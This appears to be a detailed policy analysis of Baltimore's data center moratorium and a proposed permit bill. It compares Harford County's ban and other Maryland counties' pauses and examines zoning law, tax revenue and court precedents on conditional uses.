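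The Harford County Council passed the ban, Bill 26-011, 7–0 on June 9, after 46 people spoke for and against it. WMAR-2 News' *Harford County Council unanimously votes to ban data centers* quoted the council president, Patrick Vincenti, calling it a "no-brainer". Cassilly signed it the next day, five weeks after he proposed it. Porter's bill probably took five months just to reach its committee hearing.

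Supporters of a permanent ban would have a harder time winning one in Baltimore than in Harford County. Harford's residents were fighting a proposal for a known site, and their county executive was willing to write the bill. In Baltimore, Council President Cohen has spoken of "thoughtful guardrails", and there is no sign that any councilmember has introduced a permanent ban. Harford resident Anne Blocker told her county's council that the county was not struggling economically and did not need a data center's jobs, according to CBS News' *Harford County becomes first in Maryland to outright ban data centers*. That argument is harder to make in Baltimore, where some neighborhoods badly need investment. Opponents there have to argue that data centers would bring those neighborhoods little of it, as some did at the moratorium hearings.

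### What the Harford ban covers

Bill 26-011 adds one sentence to Section 267-8(J) of the county's zoning code to prohibit data centers in every zoning district, according to Paquette (2026), in *Bill No. 26-011 Has Passed. Now Defend It*. Jimmy Paquette, a Harford resident who favors keeping out hyperscale data centers, points out that the sentence doesn't define a data center or set a minimum size, whereas Baltimore's moratorium does both.

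The missing definition matters because Harford already has a data center of a sort. Verizon operates a telecommunications facility on Carsins Run Road that has about 114,000 square feet of buildings and draws less than 5 MW by Paquette's account. A county hearing examiner called it a "communications station/data center" in 2022. The zoning code also has an older definition of a "data processing center", which includes any facility with one or more computers for processing or transmitting data. Read literally, that would cover almost any modern office. The council presumably did not mean to ban offices, but it left someone else to decide what counts as a data center.

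State Senator JB Jennings, who spoke at the June hearing, warned that the wrong terminology would shut down things the county wanted to keep. Council members said they were open to amending the language later but wanted the ban in place that night. At the same hearing, Paquette submitted a draft amendment that would prohibit facilities above 5 MW and AI computing or cryptocurrency mining of any size, but allow small telecommunications buildings under strict conditions. He worries that the current wording would be easy to challenge in court.

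The ban also changed less than the headlines suggested, because Harford's zoning code already did not permit data centers before June, as Cassilly had told petitioners. A developer would have needed the council to change the code or an official to interpret it loosely. According to WMAR-2 News' *County Executive proposes legislation to permanently ban data centers in Harford County*, the bill was meant to prevent officials from approving a data center or a developer from finding a loophole. That protection has some value to neighbors who distrust officials.

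Harford's ban, too, is permanent only in the sense that it has no end date, and a future county council could repeal it. At the May hearing, some residents asked for protection against the state overriding the ban. Cornell called the June vote "phase 1" and said his group would take its case to the legislature in Annapolis. WMAR-2 News reported that another member, named Tawney, wanted to expand the group into "Our Land, Our Home, Our Maryland".

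Baltimore could quickly write a short ban like Harford's, but the Council would still face the hardest questions, such as whether to include hospitals, universities, small server rooms and facilities under 10 MW. The city study might help answer them, and it would provide the public evidence that Vasilakopoulos said Harford's ban lacked. Supporters of a ban could therefore have good reason to want the study finished.

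### Porter's reply

At the August hearing, Porter replied to opponents that her bill would block unwanted projects and does not approve any. She is right on the narrow point that it approves none, since a developer would still have to win a Council vote.

Porter's answer largely does not address the opponents' main complaint. They object that the bill sets out how the city would approve a building, not that it approves a particular one, and they doubt that officials will refuse a wealthy developer. Porter is asking them to trust the Council to use the procedure as she intends, but she cannot promise how its other members will vote or who will sit on it in ten years.

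Porter's bill would let residents of a neighborhood testify, but councilmembers, most of whom represent other parts of the city, would make the final decision. Some of them might value the tax revenue from a data center outside their own district. It is unclear whether the bill would require the Council to reject a project that most nearby residents opposed.

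## The case for waiting for the city's study

Some opponents of Porter's bill objected mainly to its timing. The city has ordered a study of how data centers would affect Baltimore, and these opponents think the Council should read it before passing any permanent law. WMAR reported that critics at the August 27 hearing called the bill premature.

If the Council passed a permanent law that allowed data centers in the wrong zone or set a noise limit too high, a developer could win approval on those terms and operate the building for decades. Waiting for the study would do little harm by comparison, as long as the moratorium keeps large projects out.

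The Council could pass a law before the study came out and amend it afterward, but members who had already fought over data centers once might not want to reopen the debate.

### The Planning Commission's objection

News reports give few of the Planning Commission's reasons for declining to support the bill, and it is unclear what its staff recommended. The clearest reason is that commissioners did not share Porter's worry about a federal challenge to the moratorium. If the moratorium is secure, the city has much less need for a permit process before 2027.

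Neighbors also asked the commission to leave time for the study, and the commission probably found this persuasive. The city's Department of Planning, which provides the commission's staff, is conducting the study, according to CCAN Action Fund. If the commission had endorsed Porter's bill, it would have recommended permanent rules before the department finished the study.

The commission agreed with Porter that the study should include a health equity assessment. That left the department about seven months to add one before the end of March. It is unclear whether the department has changed its plans, or whether the commission's agreement obliges it to.

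### Where the Council stood

Council President Cohen has not publicly ruled out passing rules before the study is finished, but his statements suggest he would rather wait. In March he wanted to start with the pause instead of the Community Law Center's draft. WCBM quoted him as saying at the May hearing that it was important "that entire year is spent with everyone in good faith, working together". Hearings on Porter's bill could be part of that work, and Cohen's position on the bill is unclear.

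Porter wants permanent rules now, and Councilwoman Ramos was helping to draft some before the moratorium. The views of the rest of the Council are less clear, because voting for the moratorium in May did not commit anyone to a position on permanent rules. The Land Use and Transportation Committee was at least willing to hear Porter's bill six months before the study was due.

### What the study has to cover

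The moratorium law requires the study to examine energy infrastructure, utility customers, the economy, the environment and public health. At the committee hearing in May, city agencies and witnesses also raised the assessment of personal property taxes, according to Govly. These taxes could matter a great deal to the study's economic analysis, because much of a data center's value is in its computers, which are personal property.

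The data center task force that Prince George's County created in April 2025 had a similar list of subjects. The Prince George's County Planning Department (2025) describes three: energy demand and its cost to ratepayers and taxpayers; effects on air, water and woodland; and the quality of life nearby, including views, open space and how easily people could get around.

The Council required Baltimore's study to include community engagement, but it is unclear what form this will take. In Baltimore County, more than 50 people spoke at a Planning Board meeting while the county was deciding what rules to adopt. WMAR-2 News' *We should have a say* reported that the debate centered on a proposed 150 MW data center in Woodlawn. Joshua Long, an organizer who lives there, told the board that developers were putting data centers in Black and lower-income communities.

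In Prince George's County, planners worked with the architecture firm Gensler to gather residents' views and "shape future data center development strategies", a phrase that implies there will be some development. Food & Water Watch wanted Baltimore's study to cover whether the city should have data centers at all. Residents who share that view have good reason to check how the Department of Planning words its questions.

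WMAR described the study as under way in late August. There is no sign yet of a published draft or a schedule of public meetings.

### Whether the Council would have time

If the study arrives on March 31, 2027, the Council will have about 12 weeks to act before the moratorium ends in late June, or 16 if it ends in late July. Delivery at the beginning of March would add about four weeks. The moratorium took 13 weeks from introduction to signature. At that pace, a bill introduced on March 31 would become law around June 30, a week after the earlier end date and three weeks before the later one.

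Recent zoning bills show how easily a delay could happen. On September 28, the Council advanced a bill to allow denser building along Harford Road, and it gave final approval three weeks later, on October 19. The Council held both votes on the moratorium in one evening.

On September 28, the Council also voted on a bill to allow accessory dwelling units, small second homes on the same lot as a house. It failed 7–7 with one member absent (Shen, 2026, *ADU bill fails on tie vote after City Council advances bill*), and members then voted 9–5 to send it back to committee. A tie on a data center bill in June could use up all the remaining time.

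Much also depends on Councilman Ryan Dorsey, who chairs the Land Use and Transportation Committee. In October he canceled a hearing on Councilman Mark Conway's routine zoning bill. Shen (2026), in *City Council’s approval of the Harford Road Overlay bill was no surprise*, described this as retaliation for Conway's abstention on Dorsey's Harford Road bill. There is no sign that Dorsey has done the same to Porter's bill, but a chair who opposed a data center law could easily delay it for a few weeks.

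The Council could extend the moratorium, but that would take another ordinance. If that ordinance also needed 13 weeks, a member would have to introduce it between about March 23 and April 22. The Council might therefore have to start work on an extension before it had properly read the study.

Minneapolis' council adopted permanent data center rules on November 12, 2026, but the mayor vetoed them and the council sustained the veto on November 20. The City of Minneapolis' *Data centers* (2026) notes that the six-month moratorium has expired and lists a December 14 hearing on replacement rules. Baltimore's mayor can veto bills too, so Porter could fairly cite Minneapolis as a reason to start early, while someone who wants to wait for the study could cite it as a reason to extend Baltimore's moratorium well before it ends.

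### What Baltimore County's study produced

The closest preview of what the city's study might produce is a 51-page draft report that a Baltimore County task force presented to the Planning Board on July 16. The county surrounds much of the city but has its own government.

The draft would limit data centers mainly to industrial areas, according to The Banner (2026). It would prohibit them within 750 feet of homes, on farmland and outside the county's boundary for containing suburban growth. It would also end "by-right" approval, in which a project that meets the zoning rules needs no discretionary review. In overburdened and underserved communities, an administrative law judge would review each project.

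Developers would have to show that the utilities had enough capacity, limit their water use and sign agreements with the county on reducing environmental harm. They would also have to hold an extra public meeting before submitting a concept plan, and they could not receive county financial incentives.

The report found that backup generators at hyperscale data centers can reach 105 decibels, louder than a motorcycle, and recommended a limit of 55. According to WMAR-2 News' *Report on data centers in Baltimore County recommends strict regulations*, the report also found that data centers had already raised energy bills and would keep raising them for at least three years. Danita Tolson of the county's NAACP branch called the report a great start but wanted more research into sites outside minority communities.

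Much of this resembles the Community Law Center's draft, which was ready months before the county's task force reported, and that supports the lawyers' case against another year of study. Porter could cite the case-by-case review in overburdened communities in her favor, though the county would leave the decision to a judge and she would leave it to the Council.

The 750-foot setback is a better reason for a local study. Applied in every direction, it would rule out data centers on about 40 acres around a single house. Baltimore's rowhouses often stand close to industrial land, so that distance might leave very few sites, while a shorter one might expose neighbors to noise and exhaust. The Department of Planning could map the effect of several distances before the Council chose one. Without that map, councilmembers might unknowingly pass something close to a ban.

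Baltimore County also had trouble turning its study into law on schedule. The Banner reported that the county's original pause would have expired 90 days after the council received the study or on January 1, 2027, whichever came first. The Planning Board's recommendations were due on October 1, so the council would have had about 13 weeks to act, close to the shorter of the two periods Baltimore may have.

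Baltimore County Councilman David Marks said a council about to leave office "probably shouldn't be rushing through it" and proposed six more months. Bansil (2026) reported in *5 things to know about data centers in Baltimore County* that several candidates wanted a year, and that the county council approved a one-year extension on September 22. Baltimore's City Council doesn't face an election until 2028, so it would have less reason to delay a decision, but the county's experience suggests that three months is not much time.

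### The state's analysis

Maryland ordered its own study in 2025. According to the Maryland General Assembly's *Data Center Impact Analysis and Report* (2025), the state's environment department, its energy administration and the University of Maryland's business school were to assess the likely effects of data centers across the state. The legislature's staff were to combine their work into a report for the governor and lawmakers by September 1, 2026. It is unclear whether the staff met that deadline or what the study found.

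The state study has already given other officials a reason to wait. In March, the planning commission in Charles County, south of Washington, voted against a data center zoning amendment. The BayNet's *Charles County Planning Commission Votes To Deny Data Center Zoning Amendment* reports that one participant, named Earl, suggested seeing the state's results before settling long-term zoning.

A statewide report could help Baltimore with questions about the regional power grid and the Chesapeake Bay. It would be less useful for deciding how far a generator in Curtis Bay should be from the nearest house, the kind of question the city's own study could answer.

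More information should be available in January 2027, when a state registry of data centers' energy and water use takes effect. State Senator Katie Fry Hester said the registry could expose "phantom load", the apparent demand created when a developer files duplicate requests in several places. Baltimore's planners could use the registry in the last months of their study, but it would not be available in time to inform a law passed in 2026.

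### How long other counties are pausing

Four of Maryland's largest counties have chosen pauses that will probably outlast Baltimore's.

| County | Length | Scope | Likely end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baltimore County | Almost two years, including a one-year extension | All data center permits | End of 2027 |
| Anne Arundel | 15 months | New data centers; existing ones may expand | About December 2027 |
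| Montgomery | 18 months | Data centers of 25 MW or more | Early 2028 |
| Prince George's | Up to two years | Data center development | Mid-2028, or when the council passes rules |

CBS News' *Baltimore County to vote on extending data center moratorium until December 2027* (2026) gives the end date for that county's extension. The dates for the other three are estimates based on when their councils voted.

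Baltimore's development agency had wanted the same threshold for the city as Montgomery County's. *Local Governments Push Back Against Data Center Development* (Modrich, 2026) reports that Montgomery's council adopted a zoning amendment that temporarily bans the largest data centers while the county works on longer-term rules.

If Baltimore doesn't extend its moratorium, it will reopen to large projects about five months before any of these counties. Developers with nowhere else to build in central Maryland might then consider the city more seriously. Baltimore would need finished rules or a longer pause by the summer of 2027, and supporters of waiting for the study would have to secure one of them.

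### Whether longer pauses settle anything

Porter's supporters could object that officials keep extending these pauses without deciding anything. Baltimore County added a year, and Montgomery approved six months before settling on 18. A Prince George's task force had finished its report by November 2025, recommending community benefit agreements and zoning to keep data centers away from neighborhoods. The county council still gave itself up to two more years in the summer of 2026. Baltimore's study could also arrive on time and lead to no law.

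Robert Montejo, a lawyer who represents developers, told Modrich that broad moratoriums create uncertainty and can push investors toward places with more predictable rules. People who want fewer data centers in Baltimore might consider losing those investors an advantage.

David Lapp, who heads the Office of People's Counsel, thinks a pause is useful even before a county has decided what to do. State and federal regulators are still working on rules to keep households from paying for data centers' electricity, and delaying new projects "provides more time to lock in those protections", he told Azha in *Maryland county adopts a two-year moratorium on data center development*. This supports a longer moratorium, but is a weaker argument against writing zoning rules during one. Local governments already have authority over land use and noise, as Hester pointed out, and the Council could work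 on rules for both while the regulators finish theirs.

Waiting also doesn't guarantee stricter rules. Several weeks after Prince George's adopted its longer pause, Councilmember Wanika Fisher proposed a zoning amendment that could allow data centers in agricultural and residential areas. Planning staff recommended opposing the amendment, and dozens of residents urged the county's Planning Board to do so, but The Banner reported that the board took no position. The county's pause lasts only until the council passes legislation to regulate data centers, so a permissive law could end it early.

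## The case for leaving room to build

A permanent ban would stop every data center it covered, including any that Baltimore might have wanted after reviewing it more closely. People can oppose a permanent ban without wanting many data centers. The Community Law Center's draft would keep data centers out of most of the city but let developers apply to build on some industrial land.

Baltimore itself shows little sign of an organized campaign for data centers. Statewide, the Maryland Tech Council, a trade association for technology and life science companies, launched a Data Center Alliance in 2025, according to The Banner. Developers usually promise jobs and tax revenue, and industry leaders warn that Maryland could fall behind Virginia. The BayNet's *Prince George’s County Pauses Data Center Development Amid Growing Debate* reported that Maryland had fewer than 50 operating data centers,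 while Northern Virginia had several hundred.

### The development agency's request

The Baltimore Development Corporation asked the Council to raise the moratorium's threshold from 10 to 25 MW to protect other large users of power. It did not argue for data centers, and Tom Whelley, who spoke for the agency, said it agreed with the Council on policy. He also wanted the city to match what he called the state level of 25 MW, and WCBM quoted him calling the change "better safe than sorry".

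Council President Cohen answered that the ban covers only data centers. That should reassure the owner of an ordinary factory, but a building with two uses is a harder case. Suppose a drug company built a laboratory that could draw 12 MW, and used 1 MW of that for computers storing data for its offices in other cities. Cohen's original bill covered a facility or a portion of one, so the company's lawyers might wonder whether the 10 MW limit applied to the whole laboratory or only to the computer rooms.

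Whelley's higher threshold would protect that laboratory, but it would also allow real data centers. One that drew 24 MW all year would use about as much electricity as 20,000 homes. The Council could solve the problem more narrowly by counting only the power used by the computers and their cooling.

### The computing center at Bayview

The clearest example of a project that a broad ban might stop is the computing center that Johns Hopkins plans at Bayview, in East Baltimore. It would expand a research center that opened there in 2015. In May, a state board made up of the governor, treasurer and comptroller approved about $9 million for the project without discussion. Doug Donovan, a Hopkins spokesperson, told The Banner that the center would use less than 10 MW, but he could not give an exact figure.

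The center would serve biomedical research and the university's new AI institute near Remington, among other work. A ban on data centers of every size, with no exception for research, would prohibit it. Even the Community Law Center's draft, which limited accessory data centers to 1 MW, might have prohibited it, depending on how the city has zoned the campus.

Some opponents would welcome that result. A petition, *Stop The Hopkins Bayview Data Center*, had 450 verified signatures by October 2026. Its signers call on Governor Wes Moore, Mayor Scott and the City Council to stop data center construction that lacks community input and consensus. The complaint about input is partly fair, since the board spent state money on the project without debating it. But the project is a 25,000-square-foot research building, and a public hearing would address the complaint without a ban.

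Another objection in the petition is that data center developers pay little or no tax. Universities are generally exempt from property tax on buildings they use for education and research, so the Bayview center would probably add little to the city's revenue. Hopkins and 13 other nonprofits make voluntary payments instead. Bloomberg Government's *Johns Hopkins and Other Nonprofits Double Payments to Baltimore* (2025) reported that the group's combined payments will rise from $6 million in 2025 to $12 million in 2030. The argument for Bayview therefore rests on its research, because the argument about tax revenue applies only to commercial data centers.

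### What a commercial data center might pay

Baltimore taxes the equipment that businesses own as well as their land and buildings. For years its rates have been $2.248 per $100 of assessed value for real estate and $5.62 per $100 for equipment. The higher rate matters because a data center's computers can easily be worth more than the building around them.

There is no published estimate for a particular project in Baltimore, but the rates give a sense of scale. The city would collect about $1.1 million a year on a building assessed at $50 million and $5.6 million on computers and other equipment assessed at $100 million. The total, about $6.7 million, is more than all 14 nonprofits combined paid the city in 2025. The data center would also cost the city relatively little in services, because it would have no residents and therefore no children in city schools.

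The revenue would be less dependable than the first year's tax bill suggests. Assessors lower the value of computers as they age, so the tax would fall until the owner bought new ones. The Maryland Department of Commerce told legislators in a letter that state law lets local governments offer data centers a property tax exemption. A developer who was also considering another county could ask Baltimore for one. The tax argument therefore depends on the Council's willingness to refuse such a request. Baltimore County's task force recommended that the county refuse to offer incentives of its own.

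Govly's summary of the May 6 hearing gives no figures for jobs or taxes in Frederick County, which some speakers had cited as a success. The Frederick campus is also a poor guide to what Baltimore could expect. It occupies a 2,100-acre former smelting site (Overs, 2026, *What to know about data centers in Maryland*), an area equal to about 4 percent of Baltimore's land. Its original developer planned for around a gigawatt of power, 100 times the city's threshold. Crews were still building a data center near Adamstown, in the same county, in February 2026, so speakers in May could have known more about the investment Frederick had attracted than about the taxes it would collect over decades.

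Frederick shows that a data center can be built on old, vacant industrial land. Baltimore has such land too, but in much smaller parcels that are often much closer to homes.

### Jobs and street life

The employment argument is strongest for construction jobs. Virginia's legislative auditors estimated in 2024 that about 1,500 people work on a typical data center building at the busiest point. Once it opens, a 250,000-square-foot building employs about 50 people full time, roughly half of them contractors.

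These figures largely support Councilman Mark Conway's objection that data centers bring nearby businesses almost no customers. His figure of "one or two people" is too low for a large data center, but 50 workers spread over several shifts would still not bring nearby lunch counters much business.

How much this matters depends on what else could go on the site. At a waterfront development planned for homes, offices and stores, a data center could take the place of thousands of residents and customers. On a lot between a rail yard and a fuel terminal, shops were unlikely to open anyway, and the tax revenue from a data center might be the best the city could get. Conway's objection is a good reason to keep data centers out of mixed-use districts, but a weaker reason to ban them from industrial ones, where pollution and noise are more serious objections.

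### Blanchard's bill on tax increment financing

Councilman Zac Blanchard's bill to bar data centers from tax increment financing districts would not apply to most of the city. In such a district, the city records what the property is worth before development starts and sells bonds to pay for streets, sewers and parks. As new buildings raise the property's value, the tax on the increase repays the bonds.

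A data center in one of these districts could use infrastructure the city financed to attract homes and businesses. Much of the new property tax would also go to bondholders for years instead of to schools or other services. In Maryland the arrangement generally applies to real estate taxes, though, so the larger tax on the computers might still reach the city's general budget. It is unclear which of these two concerns led Blanchard to write the bill.

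A supporter of data centers could answer that an unfinished district needs new buildings to repay its bonds, and that a data center would raise property values faster than empty land. That argument would apply most directly to Baltimore Peninsula, the stalled South Baltimore development in one of these districts.

State Senate President Bill Ferguson, whose district includes the peninsula, pushed for a similar ban in state law. The Banner reported that his bill would cover every tax increment financing district in Baltimore and could rule out a data center on the peninsula. A state bill titled *Certificates of Public Convenience and Necessity and Construction of Data Centers* also proposed banning data centers in certain development districts in the city. In May, The Banner reported that the Utility RELIEF Act, a state energy law passed that spring, had blocked the plan for a data center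 on the peninsula.

If the final law covers all the districts that Ferguson wanted, Blanchard's bill would add little unless the legislature later changed the law. Neither proposal rules out data centers elsewhere. Blanchard's bill was pending in March, and it is unclear whether the Council has acted on it since.

### Who wants to build in the city

The best evidence of commercial demand comes from Baltimore Peninsula. Before leaving the project in 2025, its lead developer said the site was drawing "a lot of data center interest", The Banner reported. It is unclear from the remark how many companies had asked about the site, how large their projects would be or whether any had made an offer.

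Only about a tenth of the planned redevelopment is finished. Kevin Plank, the Under Armour founder who started it, said in December 2025 that he was stepping back from further development, which left the rest with Bank OZK, an Arkansas lender. The bank disclosed in January that it was talking to a possible buyer. It was unclear who the buyer was or what it wanted to build, though a lender with empty waterfront land has an obvious reason to consider a data center.

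Companies may also be looking at other places. BGE told CBS News in March that it works with economic development and real estate partners to "pre-screen sites" for large electricity users. The utility did not name any locations, so it is unclear whether any are in the city.

No one appears to have applied to build a large commercial data center in Baltimore. Opponents of a ban might say that this makes one unnecessary. Supporters might reply that the city would then lose nothing by passing a ban, and that it is easier to pass before a developer has bought land and hired lobbyists. The lack of applications since the moratorium began tells both sides little, because developers have little reason to apply for something the law prohibits.

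### Governor Moore's change of course

Moore spent his first years in office promoting data centers. In 2023, state utility regulators refused to exempt Aligned Data Centers from the usual approval process for 168 diesel backup generators in Frederick County, and the company dropped its plan for four data centers. Conduit Street's *Governor Moore “Disappointed” in PSC Data Center Decision, Working on Legislative Remedy* (2023) reported that Moore wanted to change the law. WUSA9 described him as "all in" on bringing the industry to Maryland.

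In 2024, the legislature unanimously passed a bill that eased restrictions on backup generators. Moore said it would "supercharge" the industry, a remark that environmental groups have since used against him. Food & Water Watch's *Governor Wes Moore’s 6 Worst Moves on Climate* (2026) also criticizes his 2025 plan to fast-track six projects, including the Frederick campus. In 2025 he also vetoed the bill ordering the state's data center study, but legislators overrode the veto in December. The state was then facing a $1.4 billion deficit, and Axios' *Maryland becomes new data center battleground as demand soars* (2025) described data centers as a way to bring in money.

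In his State of the State address in early 2026, Moore set conditions for his support. Developers would have to hire local workers, engage local governments and communities, and pay for their own power, according to WCBM's *Gov. Moore outlines energy plan in State of the State Address*.

On September 23, the day before the Baltimore committee's hearing on Porter's bill, Moore went further and signed an executive order. It creates a task force to review data centers of at least 25 MW when their developers seek state permits, incentives or other support. *Moore Signs Executive Order Setting New Rules for Maryland Data Centers* (Gibson, 2026) lists five areas for review: electricity customers and the grid, economic benefits, community input, the environment, and transparency. The task force will publish its decision on each project, and an online dashboard will track proposed data centers and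 their expected electricity and water use.

Local governments will still have the final say, so Baltimore could reject a project that the task force liked. The order would not cover a 20 MW data center, but Baltimore's moratorium does. The moratorium would not cover one either if the Council had accepted Whelley's threshold.

Moore also promised to work with legislators in 2027 to repeal the state's sales tax exemption for data centers. At Maryland's 6 percent rate, a company buying $100 million of computers would owe the state $6 million, and would owe tax again each time it replaced them. His Department of Commerce had expressed concern about a 2026 bill to end the exemption, partly because the bill had no phase-out for existing projects. Repeal would bring the state more revenue from each data center, but the city would not receive the sales tax, and some developers might build elsewhere.

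Willis and Wintrode (2026) noted in *Facing data center backlash, Moore lays out a plan* that Moore did not propose a pause or a ban. A bill for a temporary statewide ban had already stalled in a House committee in February, according to S&P Global.

Labor support is one reason Moore might want to keep building data centers. In *Moore wanted to ‘supercharge’ Maryland data centers. Now he’s changing course*, Willis and Wintrode (2026) described him as weighing an economic driver backed by labor against calls for regulation from environmentalists and community groups. Union leaders had also supported the proposed data center in Harford County. For an electrician or pipefitter, a year or more of work on a large building is valuable even if few people work there afterward. It is less certain that Baltimore residents would get those jobs, and the city would probably need a written hiring agreement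 with the developer before approving a site.

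## Would a permit process keep data centers out or let them in?

Porter describes her bill's permit process as a series of barriers, while opposing residents fear it would let data centers in. Who is right depends partly on what the zoning code would allow if the moratorium ended and the Council passed nothing else. The bill would add an obstacle if developers could already build data centers on industrial land without special permission, but if the code already kept data centers out, it would give developers a way to build them.

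### What the zoning code allows by default

Baltimore's zoning code, *Article 32 Zoning*, has tables that list the uses allowed in each type of district. A "P" means an owner can have the use without special approval, "CB" means the Board of Municipal and Zoning Appeals has to approve it, and "CO" means the Council has to pass an ordinance. A blank means the district does not allow the use. Porter's bill would presumably put a CO beside data centers in at least some districts, and the Community Law Center's draft would put a CB there.

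Section 1-208 prohibits any use missing from a table unless it fits within a "generic use" that the table lists. Generic uses are broad categories, so the city doesn't have to name every kind of business. Without an entry for data centers, a developer would need to persuade the zoning administrator that the building belonged in one of these categories, perhaps as a type of light industry or communications facility.

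Cohen's moratorium and the Community Law Center's draft each defined "data center," which suggests that the code did not. Montgomery County had treated data centers as a communications facility because it had no separate category for them, according to its Office of Legislative Oversight. A moratorium bill from the Howard County Council tried to prevent this by providing that data centers "shall not be considered under any other approved use" during its pause.

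Baltimore's zoning administrator could probably find a category for a data center in at least some industrial districts. Councilmembers and city agencies treated the moratorium as necessary, and the Community Law Center wanted new rules to confine data centers to certain zones. Neither the moratorium nor the rules would have been urgent if everyone agreed that the existing code kept data centers out. This evidence is indirect, and it is unclear whether the city has ever formally ruled on the question.

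A developer might also be able to seek approval from the zoning board. Under the City of Baltimore's *§ 3-202. Board of Municipal and Zoning Appeals*, the board can authorize uses the code does not list, subject to § 1-217, though it is unclear how much that section limits the board. Neighbors would get a public hearing, with a notice posted on the property. If the zoning administrator instead decided that a data center was an ordinary permitted use, they might get no hearing, though someone could appeal the decision to the board.

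Section 1-209 prohibits seven uses throughout the city, including incinerators and nuclear power plants, and bars anyone from inferring that a use is legal because it is not on the list. If the moratorium added large data centers to this list, the developer of a 9 MW building could not claim that the Council had implicitly approved smaller ones.

Porter's bill could therefore tighten the law even if the Council never rejected a project under it. Once a table names a specific use, § 1-208 prevents anyone from treating it as part of a generic use in the same table. A data center that met the bill's definition would need the Council's approval, regardless of the zoning administrator's view. A ban would close the same loophole, but it wouldn't give developers a way to apply for approval.

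### What Maryland courts presume about a conditional use

The residents' suspicion has a basis in Maryland law. When a council makes something a conditional use in a district, courts presume that the use is generally acceptable there. An applicant still has to meet every requirement in the code, but does not have to show that the neighborhood needs or wants the project.

The main precedent is *Schultz v. Pritts* (1981), which concerned a proposed funeral home in Carroll County. Maryland's highest court held that officials could refuse a conditional use for its harmful effects only if those effects at the proposed site would be "above and beyond those inherently associated with" the use elsewhere in the zone. Some people will dislike living near a funeral home wherever it is, so that dislike alone is not a reason to refuse one, but a dangerous entrance on a particular road could be.

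The court clarified the test in *People's Counsel v. Loyola College* (2008). Loyola wanted to build a retreat center in rural Baltimore County. Opponents argued that the college had to compare the center's effects at its chosen site with those at other sites in the zone. The court disagreed and focused on the neighborhood around the proposed site, so an applicant does not have to prove that it has found the best place to build.

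This test could weaken many of the objections to data centers. If all large data centers need diesel generators, a developer could argue that some exhaust and noise are normal for a data center and that the Council accepted them when it made data centers a conditional use. Residents would need evidence about the particular site, such as a school beside the generators or existing pollution that made additional exhaust more dangerous.

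Porter's health equity assessment could provide that evidence, but it would be less useful if it described only the effects of data centers in general, because a developer could call those effects inherent.

It may also be hard to say what is normal for a data center. In January, staff advising the Montgomery County Planning Board (2026) cited the "lack of robust regulatory history" when they set out alternatives for that county's rules. Developers and neighbors could each hire experts to describe a typical facility, and the Council or a court would have to choose between their descriptions.

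Written standards would give Baltimore firmer grounds to refuse a data center. If the law required data centers to stay below 55 decibels at the property line, a project that could not meet that limit would not qualify for a permit, even if every other data center were just as loud. The Community Law Center's draft includes such standards. If Porter's bill has none, adding them would probably strengthen it more than giving the Council wider discretion.

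Developers might be able to get exceptions to those standards, called variances. In April 2025, the Council unanimously passed Bill 25-0006, which let property owners seek variances from almost any provision of the zoning code except sign rules. Baltimore Brew's *City Council is poised to pass zoning law with major implications* (2025) reported that the bill removed the requirement to show uniqueness and unnecessary hardship. The community activist Joan Floyd said a gas station limited to eight pumps could now ask for ten. A data center developer might ask for a shorter setback. But a variance can't authorize a use that the district does not allow, according to the City of Baltimore's *Applications and Authorizations*, so a developer could not use one to get around a ban.

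### How much freedom the Council would have

*Schultz* and *Loyola* concerned decisions by appointed boards, while Porter wants elected councilmembers to decide. The Council has long had this power under state law. An older statute, reproduced in a Maryland General Assembly bill, preserved the city's right to grant conditional uses "by ordinance" when its zoning law authorized them.

The Council still has to follow standards. Under the City of Baltimore's *§ 5-406. Approval standards*, neither the board nor the Council may approve a conditional use without finding that it:

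- would not endanger public health, safety or welfare
- would not conflict with another law, including an urban renewal plan
- would not be contrary to the public interest
- would be in harmony with the purpose of the zoning code

These findings give opponents several grounds for objecting. Their text restricts approvals. The heading above them, "Limited criteria for denying", suggests that they protect applicants, but the headings in the zoning code are not law.

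The same section lists 14 factors that the board must consider where appropriate, including traffic, the adequacy of utilities, the character of the neighborhood and the site's distance from homes and schools. The list mentions only the board, but the Council must consider "the standards required by this subtitle" before making its findings, so a court could decide that the factors apply to the Council too.

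A court might also review the Council's decision if it voted by ordinance. In *Maryland Overpak v. Baltimore* (2006), the state's highest court held that the Council had acted more like a judge than a legislature when it passed an ordinance for one development site. A developer could use that reasoning to argue that councilmembers must decide based on the evidence from the hearing. If a member had promised to oppose every data center, the developer might then have grounds to claim bias.

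That would undermine Porter's claim that her bill blocks any project that "does not align with the community", as WMAR quoted her. Hundreds of residents could testify against a data center, but their number would not be legal evidence of harm. If a developer met every standard and nobody presented evidence about the site, a court could overturn a refusal.

In practice, the Council could stop a project more easily than the zoning board could. Each project would need its own bill, and a committee chair could decline to give it a hearing. It is less clear how a court would review that refusal, since it would have no ordinance or findings to examine and would be unlikely to order councilmembers to vote yes. Porter's bill is therefore probably a stronger barrier than the conditional-use cases alone suggest, but much of its strength would be political.

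### What happens when someone goes to court

A disappointed developer or an affected neighbor can generally ask the Circuit Court for Baltimore City to review a zoning decision, and then appeal to a higher court. The judge reviews the city's record rather than holding a new hearing on whether the project is a good idea. Courts usually accept the city's factual findings if the record contains enough evidence for them, but they correct legal mistakes.

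Neighbors sometimes win appeals against conditional uses. In 2020, a developer applied to build a Checkers drive-through restaurant on Gwynns Falls Parkway, and the zoning board approved it as a conditional use. Opponents argued there was evidence of "unique harm and safety concerns at the site". The circuit court upheld the approval, but the appeals court vacated the judgment and sent the case back for further proceedings, according to an opinion published by Maryland Courts.

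Developers also sue over refusals, as the company behind a proposed health clinic at 701 McCulloh Street did when the board turned it down. A data center developer would probably have much more money at stake, so the city should expect a lawsuit if it refused a large project. A detailed health assessment would help the city's lawyers only if the Council's reasons for refusing matched the assessment's findings.

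A permit process may be more likely to lead to approval with conditions than to refusal. The City of St. Louis' *Armory Innovation Data Center Project Conditional Use Permit Provisions* (2026) lists nine areas in which the data center's developer must meet requirements or make commitments. The conditions are meant to reduce the project's effects on the city's infrastructure and the surrounding community. Residents who want strict rules might welcome such a permit, but it would still allow a data center, which residents who want none are trying to prevent.

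### How secure a moratorium or ban would be

Baltimore has a good legal basis for banning a use. *Md. Code, Land Use § 10-202* lets the city regulate the "location and use of buildings" to promote health, safety and general welfare. The city already bans seven uses everywhere. A citywide ban would be ordinary legislation, so the Council would not have to find each possible site unsuitable, which a permit process might require.

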